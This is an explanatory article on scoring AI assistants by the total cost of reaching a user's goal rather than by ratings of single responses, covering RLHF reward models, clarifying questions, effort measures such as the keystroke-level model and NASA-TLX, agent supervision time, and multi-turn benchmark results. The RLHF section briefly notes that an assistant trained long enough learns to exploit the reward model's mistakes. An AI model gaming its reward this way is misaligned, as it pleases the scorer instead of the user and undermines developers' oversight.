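# Scoring AI assistants by the total cost of reaching a goal instead of by ratings of single responses

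## What is the difference between rating a response and scoring a conversation?

One stage of training an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude relies on human judgements. A person reads one message from the assistant and records how good it is, or compares two candidate messages and records which is better. This judgement is called a per-response rating, and the person gives it without seeing how the conversation continues.

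Another way to judge an assistant is to check, after the conversation ends, whether the user reached the goal and how much time, reading, typing and correcting it took. The idea is older than language models. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on dialogue systems that considered both the outcome of a task and the interaction that led to it. The two methods often favour the same assistant, but they differ when a response that looks good by itself leads to a long and tiring exchange.

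### How choices become a training signal

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Next they collect human choices between responses and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a number. Then they train the assistant to produce responses with high numbers. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers, human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts in the final training.

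The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example of such a choice. A user asks whether the assistant knows who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The rater preferred the longer reply. Raters often mark how much better one response is on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the mark to a simple choice before training. Developers ask for choices because comparing two answers is much easier than writing a good one.

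To get from choices to numbers, developers assume that every response has an underlying score, and that raters choose more consistently when the gap between two scores is larger. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

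If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of the next word. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by lowering the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response). Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the accuracy of early reward models on new choices at 60 to 75% at best.

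Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If training continues long enough, the assistant learns to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the average score, equal to β times the assistant's distance from the model it started as, and train the assistant to maximise the result. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to its starting point.

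RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, human preferences mainly influence style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

In the standard setup, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode. Lambert writes that "no state transitions exist", since prompts come from a fixed data set and the response has no effect on which prompt comes next. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat the task as a contextual bandit, the technical name for such a one-step problem. The prompt may contain earlier turns, each made up of a user message and the assistant's response, so a rater can consider what came before the response but not what follows it. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and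 colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that RLHF applied to a chat of many turns in effect sets this factor to zero.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, represents a conversation as a sequence of inputs and responses: q1, r1, q2, r2, and so on to the last turn, T. A single exchange is the case where T equals one. The conversation also has an underlying state, which includes the user's goals and the progress of the task. Each response changes the state, and the state shapes the next input. The assistant therefore faces a sequential decision problem, in which it picks a response, receives a reply and picks again.

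The problem is hard because the assistant isn't given the user's goal. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the user opens with a request and has further information, such as requirements that the request leaves out. The assistant can learn this information only from the user's replies, which depend on what the assistant has just written. This is why a clarifying question, which the assistant asks to learn what the user wants before it acts, can be valuable even though it gives the user nothing usable at the time. All of its value comes from the responses that follow it.

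Other moves have delayed effects too. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sales assistant that opens with too high a price. The message looks like a mistake on its own, but it may be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

A test can contain several turns and still not measure how much work the user must do to reach a goal. MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn dialogues, fixes the user's messages in advance, so a poor first response creates no extra work for the user in the second turn. Li and colleagues call such tests static. Scoring a conversation requires a user who reacts to the assistant's responses. That user can be a person or a user simulator, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user.

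With such a conversation in hand, the whole-conversation reward R is:

R = task success − cost weight × interaction cost

Task success is whether, or how far, the user's goal was met at the end, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Interaction cost is the time and effort the user spent writing, reading, waiting, checking and correcting; researchers measure it in minutes, words, turns or other units. The cost weight is the amount of task success subtracted for each unit of cost. If the unit is a minute and the weight is 0.05, twenty minutes of the user's time cancel out one complete success. If the weight is zero, R equals task success, while a very high weight makes a quick failure score better than a slow success.

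Zeng and colleagues train an assistant on a reward of this form. Their cost combines the number of user turns with the length of both sides' messages, and they compute success and cost once, for the complete conversation. Someone still has to choose how much weight to give the cost. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert warns that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, because costs are physical and measurable, whereas preferences are relational and unstable. The weight puts a measurable cost on the same scale as the value of a result, and measuring reading time can't determine what the weight should be.

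### An example: the 480-word letter

Suppose a user wants a 480-word letter but leaves some necessary facts out of the request. The user reads 240 words a minute and types 40. Assistant A drafts the letter immediately, based on wrong assumptions. The user reads the draft, types a 40-word correction, reads a second draft that is still wrong, types another 40 words, and reads a third draft that is right. Assistant B first asks a 24-word question, gets a 20-word answer, and then writes the right letter.

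| What the user does | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a question | none | 24 words, 0.1 minute |
| Reads drafts | three drafts, 6 minutes | one draft, 2 minutes |
| Types | two corrections, 2 minutes | one answer, 0.5 minute |
| Total | 8 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

Both conversations end with the letter the user wanted, so task success is 1 in each. At a cost weight of 0.05 per minute, A's conversation scores 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.60 and B's scores 1 − 0.05 × 2.6 = 0.87. Because task success is equal, B scores higher at any weight above zero.

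This count is crude because it leaves out the opening request (which is the same for A and B), the time spent waiting, and the effort of working out what is wrong with a draft. It also assumes that the user reads every draft to the end. If the user stopped reading each wrong draft a quarter of the way through, A's total would fall to 5 minutes, which is still almost twice B's.

Now suppose a rater sees only the first message from each assistant, a finished letter from A and a question from B. The rater may well prefer A, particularly if nothing on the screen shows that the letter rests on wrong assumptions. If 73 of 100 raters preferred A, a reward model fitted to their choices would score the letter one point higher than the question, and reinforcement learning would then make the assistant more likely to draft immediately when given similar requests.

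Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that existing models so often guess at the meaning of an ambiguous request because of how annotators rate responses. Annotators normally rank candidates for the next assistant message only, which makes it hard to judge how useful a question is and may lead them to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers". Lang and colleagues reach the same view by arguing that a rater comparing a direct answer with a question would need to see how the user replies and what the assistant then does with the reply.

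Zeng and colleagues show a case much like the letter, using real outputs from two assistants given the same writing request. One answered immediately, and the user read three long drafts and wrote two corrections. The other asked about the tone first, and the user accepted the first draft it showed. Zeng and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The question also wasn't the only reason the user had less to do, because the second assistant predicted the user's reaction to a hidden draft and revised it before showing any draft.

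### When the two scores agree

Rating a response and scoring a conversation give much the same result when the request is complete. If the user's opening message contains all the facts the letter needs, A's first draft is right. The user spends 2 minutes with A and 2.6 with B, whose question now only causes delay. A rater who prefers A's first message will rank the assistants the same way as a whole-conversation reward, because that message is A's whole conversation. The rater must still be able to tell a right letter from a wrong one, and must count the reader's time against a response.

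Agreement is also possible when the request is incomplete, provided the rater correctly foresees what each message will lead to. Knox and colleagues supply the formal argument. RLHF methods commonly assume that a rater's choice reflects only the reward earned within the piece of behaviour on display. Knox and colleagues consider raters who judge by regret instead, meaning how far an action falls short of the best available course. The corresponding quantity is the optimal advantage of an action:

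optimal advantage = (expected result of taking the action and then acting as well as possible) − (expected result of acting as well as possible from the start)

The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other. If ratings measure exactly this, an assistant that picks the top-rated action at every step also gets the best possible result over the whole conversation. It doesn't need to plan ahead, because each rating already accounts for the action's effect on the rest of the conversation. Errors in the learned scores weaken this guarantee.

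If B's question is the best opening for the letter, the best possible score is 0.87. After A's wrong first draft, the best possible outcome is one correction and then the right letter, which takes 5 minutes in all and scores 0.75. The optimal advantage of drafting immediately is therefore −0.12. But A made a second mistake and ended at 0.60, which is 0.27 below the best course. To predict the real cost, a rater has to know how this particular assistant will continue, as well as which facts the user has left out.

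In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) measure regret against what the model in use goes on to do. They argue that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, so a preference can reverse when the imagined future changes. A rater who expects B's question to lead straight to the right letter will choose B, while a rater with the same tastes who expects four more questions will choose A. The recorded choice does not show which future the rater had in mind. Experiments are needed to find out how well people's ratings track the cost of real conversations.

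### Three roles for a whole-conversation score

A developer who can compute R might replace per-response ratings with it and train the assistant on finished conversations. The reinforcement learning stage in Zeng and colleagues' work has this form, since its reward includes task success and user effort but no rating of individual responses.

The conversation score R could also supplement ratings, which would still shape qualities such as tone while R encouraged the model to reach the goal efficiently. The two can be used at different stages of training. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post on recent research, describes how the developers of CollabLLM, an assistant for collaborative tasks, started with a model already trained with RLHF and trained it further using the scores given to simulated conversations.

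In the remaining role, developers train the assistant as before and use the score only to compare finished models. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate software tools on a user's behalf, gives credit only for completed tasks and reduces it for excess turns and tool calls. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which tests how models clarify what a user means, reports success rates and a reward that subtracts costs and penalties. Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 had respectable success rates at identifying the user's intent but received much lower rewards, while GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned high rewards at low cost.

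## How can the effort a conversation costs a person be measured?

The estimate of the user's effort in the letter example used word counts and two assumed speeds, so it left much out. Since the 1980s researchers have measured parts of this effort, first for text editors and human conversation and later for search engines and AI agents. Each measure leaves out some part of the effort that another includes.

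### Keystrokes and pauses

The keystroke-level model predicts how long an experienced user will need for a routine task on a computer. An analyst lists every action the task requires, looks up a standard time for each and adds up the times (Card, Moran and Newell, 1983, *The Keystroke-Level Model*). The model has six kinds of action, called operators.

| Operator | What the user does | Time in seconds |
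|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key or button | 0.08 to 1.20, depending on skill |
| P | Points at something with the mouse | 1.1 |
| H | Moves a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 |
| D | Draws lines with the mouse | depends on their number and length |
| M | Prepares mentally for the next step | 1.35 |
| R | Waits for the system | depends on the system |

One of their examples is replacing a five-letter word with another. In POET, an editor that works by typed commands, the task takes 15 keystrokes and 4 mental preparations. At 0.2 seconds per key for a skilled typist and 1.35 seconds per preparation, the total is 15 × 0.2 + 4 × 1.35 = 8.4 seconds. In BRAVO, which has a mouse, the user points once, moves a hand twice, presses 8 keys and mentally prepares twice, for a total of 6.2 seconds. Reaching for the mouse takes time, but the user saves more by typing and pausing less.

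Card, Moran and Newell tested the model on 28 experienced users and 14 tasks. Its typical error was 21% of the average predicted time. The test conditions favoured the model, though, because the experimenters told the users which method to follow, let them practise, and threw out about a third of the observations, in which the user had made a significant error or used another method.

The model also covers only the time a user takes to carry out a task. The time spent working out what to do is counted separately. It was 2 to 3 seconds when people copied corrections from a marked-up manuscript, 5 to 30 seconds in routine design work, and longer in creative writing. Deciding what to ask an assistant for, and how to word it, is closer to writing than to copying corrections, so for many prompts the model leaves out what may be the largest part of the user's effort.

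People who don't know the best route need more effort than the model predicts. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Available but Not Usable*, recorded the fewest clicks and screens an expert needed to change privacy and safety settings on four social media platforms, then watched 11 teenagers try the same tasks. Most attempts took more than the expert's minimum, though the comparison is a little rough because the expert always began at the home screen and the teenagers began wherever their previous task had ended. A word count of a finished message also leaves out the writer's deletions, which are common even in routine writing. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues logged people's ordinary work with text editors for a 1982 study and found that only about half of the keystrokes entered text and about an eighth deleted something.

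### How fast do people read and type?

The letter example used a typing speed of 40 words a minute, which Card, Moran and Newell give for an average typist who isn't a secretary, at 0.28 seconds per key. With five keystrokes to a word, the usual convention in typing tests, a 40-word correction takes 56 seconds, close to the minute allowed in the example. The assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute is also realistic. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 reading studies put the average for silent reading of English non-fiction at 238, with most adults between 175 and 300.

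Individuals differ much more in typing than in reading. The slowest typist in the keystroke-level table needs 1.2 seconds per key, fifteen times as long as the fastest, and manages about 10 words a minute. These differences change the letter's minutes as follows:

| User | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 240 words a minute, types 40 | 8.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Reads 300, types 40 | 6.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
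| Reads 240, types 20 | 10.0 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Reads 240, types 10 | 14.0 minutes | 4.1 minutes |

B takes less effort at any reading or typing speed, because A's user has to read and type more. Speed matters when one design requires more reading and the other more typing. Suppose assistant C writes three different 480-word letters and lets the user pick one, while assistant D asks questions that take 80 words to answer and then writes a single letter. C's user reads 960 extra words, which takes 4 minutes. D's user spends 2 minutes typing at 40 words a minute but 8 minutes at 10. If we ignore the time needed to read D's questions, the two designs take the same time for someone who types 20 words a minute. A developer who fits an effort formula to the average user will pick D for everyone, even though people who type more slowly than that are better off with C.

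### The work of being understood

Measuring how long a person types doesn't separate useful typing from typing that only clears up a misunderstanding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) provides a psychological framework for the second kind. It defines grounding as the process by which two people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. What a speaker says counts as a contribution only once the listener has given evidence of understanding it. In one of the paper's recordings, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. They take two extra turns to confirm the question, with Barbara asking "have a car?" and Alan saying "yeah", before she answers no.

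Clark and Brennan divide the cost of communicating into separate costs, including those of formulating a message, producing it, receiving it, understanding it, waiting, and repairing a mistake. In these terms, the letter example counted a minute for A's user to produce each correction and nothing for formulating it. Their framework doesn't supply the missing number either, because it names the costs without giving them a common unit.

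*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) introduced the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This explains why speakers often begin with a rough description. One participant described an abstract figure as a person ice skating with two arms, in a questioning tone that invited the partner to confirm or ask for more. Finding a perfect description alone would have taken more effort than getting help. Users who send an assistant a short, incomplete request may be doing the same thing, but this works only if the assistant asks a question when it needs to.

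The evidence for the principle of least collaborative effort is mixed. Davies (2006) coded how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues and statistically tested hypotheses derived from several rival principles. The data best supported the principle of least individual effort, by which people save their own work, over the collaborative version. If Davies is right, users will keep their requests short even when a longer one would save everybody trouble.

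The combined effort of user and assistant is the wrong measure of interaction cost, because an assistant doesn't get tired and its work affects the user only through waiting time and price. The assistant should therefore do more of the repairing. Clark and Brennan observe that speakers prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns. An assistant that revises a hidden draft before showing it, as the second assistant in Zeng and colleagues' example did, follows the same preference and can revise far more than a human speaker could.

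The time and effort a turn takes also depend on the medium. Brennan points out in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people who write e-mails or letters present larger chunks before checking for understanding than people who are talking, because handing over the turn takes more time and effort. A count of turns doesn't capture this difference, since it gives the same weight to a clarifying question asked in speech and one asked by e-mail, where the answer may arrive the next day.

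### Asking the user how hard it was

Time alone doesn't capture effort, because two people can spend the same ten minutes with an assistant while one is relaxed and the other is close to giving up. The standard way to measure the difference is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly the task went. The person also compares the six in all fifteen possible pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was chosen, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings.

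Suppose a user rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), effort 60 (weight 4), frustration 70 (weight 3), time pressure 40 (weight 2), performance 30 (weight 1) and physical demand 5 (weight 0). The weighted score is (400 + 240 + 210 + 80 + 30 + 0) / 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the pairwise step and take the plain average, which is 47.5 here, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

The index has drawbacks as the cost term in a whole-conversation reward. People fill it in once, at the end, so it can't show which turn caused the frustration. Because one of its six scales asks how well the task went, a failed conversation would lose points under both task success and cost. A researcher could drop that scale, but the questionnaire would still take the user's time and attention.

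### Charging a search engine for the user's time

Search engine researchers ran into the problem of cost earlier than the developers of assistants. Traditional measures reward a search engine for placing relevant documents near the top of the list, as though every document took equally long to read. Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-Based Calibration of Effectiveness Measures*, proposed replacing position with time. Their measure, time-biased gain, has this general form:

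time-biased gain = sum over results of (value of the result × D(time needed to reach it))

D starts at 1 and shrinks as time passes because fewer and fewer users are still searching. If D halves every four minutes, a useful document that takes 2 minutes to reach counts for 0.71 and one that takes 8 minutes counts for 0.25. Clarke (2013), in *Time-Biased Gain*, explains that a time-based measure can account for document length, near-duplicates and the summaries that help people decide what to open. The result has a meaningful unit, such as the number of relevant documents the user sees.

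Near-duplicates also matter in conversations, because A's second and third drafts probably repeat most of the first and the user can skip the repeated passages.

Leif Azzopardi's economic models of search ask how a sensible user would respond to such costs. Let a query cost c_q and let examining one result cost c_a. A user who makes Q queries and examines A results for each of them pays Q × (c_q + c_a × A). Suppose the benefit is k × Q^α × A^β, where exponents below one mean that each further query or result adds less than the one before. If α is larger than β, the cheapest way to reach a given benefit is to examine this many results per query:

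A* = β × c_q / ((α − β) × c_a)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the formula reduces to c_q / c_a. A user who needs 15 seconds to write a query and 5 seconds to look at a result should look at 3 results before trying another query, or 6 if writing the query takes 30 seconds. The extension of these models to conversational search also counts the effort of answering a question from the system.

The minutes a researcher observes therefore depend partly on how people adapt to the assistant. People read more when typing is a burden and skim when answers are long, so changing the design changes their behaviour as well as the effort each action takes. Estimating the effort for a new design from old habits and new word counts will give the wrong total.

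### People and agents on the same tasks

Measuring people is slow and expensive. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could stand in for people using programs that run in a text terminal and take keyboard input. Six people with more than five years of programming experience each attempted 84 tasks in 15 programs, such as finding a setting or editing an entry. An agent built on the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted every task three times, with the same instructions and a text version of the same screens. A program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

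Hu and colleagues measure interpretation cost and operation cost separately. Interpretation cost is the work of understanding the screen and deciding what to do. For the agent, they count reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that the model writes to itself before acting. For people, they use the time from the first screen until the person submits the task, which only approximates interpretation cost because it includes typing. Operation cost is the number of keys pressed by the agent or the person.

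People completed 76.4% of their first attempts and the agent completed 82.9% of its runs. These rates are similar, but people and the agent often failed at different tasks. Hu and colleagues compared the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| What Hu and colleagues compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
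| Completion rate | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Human time and agent reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Keys pressed | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

Tasks that took people longer also tended to require more reasoning from the agent, even though the agent was a poor predictor of which tasks people would complete. The pattern held when Hu and colleagues switched to other DeepSeek models and other ways of showing the screen. Part of the agreement on key presses is trivial, because everybody has to type a long text if the task requires one. When keys that type characters are excluded, the correlation drops to 0.48.

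An agent can therefore help to rank tasks by effort, but it can't predict how many minutes a task will take a given person. Even among these six experts, average time per task ranged from 32 to 206 seconds. The slowest took more than six times as long as the fastest but pressed only 1.4 times as many keys, so a log of key presses would have shown almost none of the difference in time. The intervals in the table are also wide, and an assistant can misunderstand a request in a way that a terminal program can't, so the agent might rank conversations more or less accurately than it ranks terminal tasks.

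Hu and colleagues don't add the two costs because seconds, tokens and key presses are different units. A training reward has to be a single number, so anyone who includes both costs in one must decide how many key presses equal a second of thought, in addition to choosing the cost weight.

### Turns, tokens and the cost of checking

Most work on language models uses simpler counts, such as the turns and message lengths in Zeng and colleagues' reward. They are attractive because a program can extract them from any chat log, across millions of conversations, without observing anyone. They are also nearly all that a user simulator can provide. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a user's preferences between sessions. It completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative, with fewer timeouts and less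 user effort. However, the users were simulated, and simulated users don't get tired or leave the chat to look something up.

Counts of turns and tokens are weak measures of human effort. A user turn may be the word "yes" or a page of corrections. A thousand tokens of code that the user runs without reading take less attention than a hundred tokens of legal advice, and reasoning tokens add only waiting time unless they are displayed. An assistant can halve the number of turns by asking four questions in one message, but the total work may stay the same.

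These counts most often miss the effort of checking. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives the example of deleting a file by dragging it to an on-screen trash can. An experienced user needs 5.9 seconds. A new user also stops to verify that the file is selected, that the trash can has lit up and that it bulges afterwards, and has to search the screen for things the expert finds without looking. Kieras gives a total of 12.6 seconds for the new user, although the listed steps add up to 11.9 at the recommended 1.2 seconds per mental step. Either way, the new user takes about twice as long but makes the same mouse movements, so a log of clicks would show no difference. Kieras adds that experienced users sometimes make errors because they skip the checks.

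Hu and colleagues describe a case in which a program's design changed how much work it took to check a result. An agent had to add a line to a card in two versions of the same program. One version displayed the updated card and a message naming the file it had changed, while the other showed the new text only inside the open card. The agent always succeeded with both, but it averaged 14 key presses and 1,500 reasoning tokens with the confirmation, and 45.7 key presses and 61,400 tokens without it. Most of the extra work went into finding out whether the change had been saved. A person might have moved on without checking, so these figures may not reflect human effort.

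Conversation logs often don't show when a user is checking an assistant's answer. The user opens a source, runs the code or phones a colleague, and the log shows only a pause, which could also be a break. Suppose the finished letter contains five facts and each takes a minute to look up. B's conversation then takes 7.6 minutes instead of 2.6, with the same turns and tokens. If the user decides not to check, the measured time stays low, but a mistake may surface weeks after the conversation ended. Reading speeds don't help estimate checking time, since they describe how fast people read text they have no reason to doubt.

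To measure effort better, researchers would have to track what users do outside the chat window. They can record screens, as Dong and colleagues did, or ask people afterwards how long they spent verifying a result. Both methods are practical for dozens of participants, but neither produces the millions of scores that ordinary logs could supply for training.

### When an agent works alone

An agent that writes software or does research may work for hours after one request. The conversation then has few turns, the user reads little of what the agent produces along the way, and most of the user's effort goes into supervising the agent.

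Elapsed time is a poor measure of that cost. The keystroke-level model already contains the reason. It counts a system's response time only when the user has to wait, so if a computer takes 2 seconds and the user spends 1.35 of them preparing the next step, the model charges 0.65. In the same way, an agent that runs for 90 minutes while its user does other work costs the user almost nothing during that time. The cost comes from the moments when the user has to pay attention:

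supervision time = briefing + idle waiting + interruptions × (time to decide + time to get back to other work) + review

In an invented but plausible example, a user spends 5 minutes on instructions and then turns to other work. The agent stops 12 times to ask for permission, for instance to install a program or delete a file. The user needs 20 seconds to judge each request and another minute to get back into the other work, which adds up to 16 minutes. Reviewing the result takes 25 minutes. The user has then spent 46 minutes in total, though the chat log might contain only one message and 12 clicks.

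Users lose most of the time in these interruptions to getting back to other work. If the agent collects its requests into three batches, the user still spends 4 minutes judging them but only 3 minutes getting back to work, and the total falls to 37 minutes. The agent may then have to wait for an answer. That delays the result without adding to the user's effort, so a researcher should record the delay separately.

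Removing the permission requests altogether would save the full 16 minutes, but the user gains time overall only if review grows by less than that, and a user who approved nothing along the way has more to reconstruct at the end. Review is the hardest part to shorten because it is the checking problem on a larger scale. The agent may have changed forty files, and the user would also have to verify any summary of what it did. Hu and colleagues' example suggests that evidence the user can inspect quickly, such as the name of each changed file, could shorten review.

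Spending more time supervising an agent is sometimes better than spending less. *Completion ≠ Collaboration* (Shen et al., 2025) proposes judging agents by how much more useful their work becomes as the user puts in more effort. Ten minutes spent redirecting an agent may be the most productive part of a project. A reward for the whole conversation can credit those minutes only if they improve the result. If each minute of the user's time lowers the reward by 0.05, the ten minutes have to raise task success by at least 0.5 to keep the reward from falling.

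## Do people's ratings reflect what a conversation cost them?

Developers can't follow every user outside the chat window, but they already collect many ratings. If people gave lower ratings when a conversation took more effort, the ratings would measure that effort without extra data collection. A person rating a single response would have to foresee the rest of the conversation to do this. A person rating a finished session has seen the whole conversation, but may still judge the result and forget the effort.

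### Answers and questions

Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators favour complete answers over clarifying questions. Much of the evidence for this is indirect because it comes from models trained on people's preferences rather than from watching raters choose.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three grounding acts, which help people establish mutual understanding: asking what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for charitable donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative based on the same preceding conversation, and GPT-4 labelled the grounding acts in both.

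On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as teachers did (11.6% of messages versus 12.0%), but it acknowledged the other person far less often than emotional supporters did (1.1% versus 12.9%). It never asked a clarifying question in the support and donation conversations.

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested ten saved copies from each. Training on example answers made no difference to how well the model's grounding acts matched the ones people had used at the same points. Training on preferences made the match steadily worse, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgments rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. The model increasingly used them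 where people had not.

In the preference data, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. But these preferences were synthetic, so they aren't evidence of what human raters like, and the count includes any question, even a closing offer of more help. Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. In those models, grounding acts became 7% to 12% less frequent, depending on the training method, and their agreement with people's choices fell by about 40%. Human preferences therefore also seem to favor responses with fewer grounding acts, although the drop in frequency was modest.

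Shaikh and colleagues suggest that raters who see a single exchange can agree on accuracy, relevance and clarity, which favours immediately useful responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two more biases in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its support messages, compared with 27.9% for people, and it barely improved at choosing when to ask.

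### When the request arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a good response to a complete request predicts a good conversation, using correctness scores instead of ratings. If it did, ignoring later turns would matter less.

The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. For example, they split an arithmetic problem about making snowballs into five pieces. The first asked only how long a boy would need to get ready, and the others gave details such as how fast he made snowballs, how many he needed and how fast they melted. A user simulator revealed at most one piece per turn, and the conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the simulator ran out of pieces. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000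 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces, with an average loss of 39%. The scores of GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the test, show the pattern:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
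| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is a control in which the assistant receives the same reworded pieces together. Scores averaged 95.1% of the original across all models, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) with its worse ones (the 10th). The better runs' scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same request could succeed one day and fail the next.

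Laban and colleagues identify four causes. Models propose a full solution too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They rely on their own wrong drafts, give too little weight to the middle turns, and write long answers that introduce further assumptions. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their responses were a third longer.

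Raters of single responses seem to like early, long and complete answers. Preference training could plausibly teach models to give such answers, but Laban and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

The simulated users were unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They never changed their minds and always eventually supplied all the necessary information, so Laban and colleagues think real losses are larger. But a real user can point out mistakes in a draft, whereas the simulator just revealed the next piece of the request. Few people reveal a request one fact at a time, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when it came in only two pieces.

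### Newer models on similar tests

Most newer models still lose accuracy, but less than earlier ones did. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026) reports that when Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues ran the same six kinds of task on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok had the best score on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so a ranking based on single responses would not have identified the most robust model.

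They also replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. On coding tasks it lowered scores on average, presumably because earlier drafts often contain useful work. Early drafts can therefore mislead the assistant as well as waste the user's reading time, but deleting all of them is not a reliable fix.

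The loss is smaller when the assistant can look things up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered questions that require several linked facts, mostly with the help of retrieved documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model overall, lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7 points, but the gap between its better and worse runs nearly doubled.

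Scores show a similar decline on real questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' question threads, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The later questions may be harder, though, which is a problem the split-request tests avoid.

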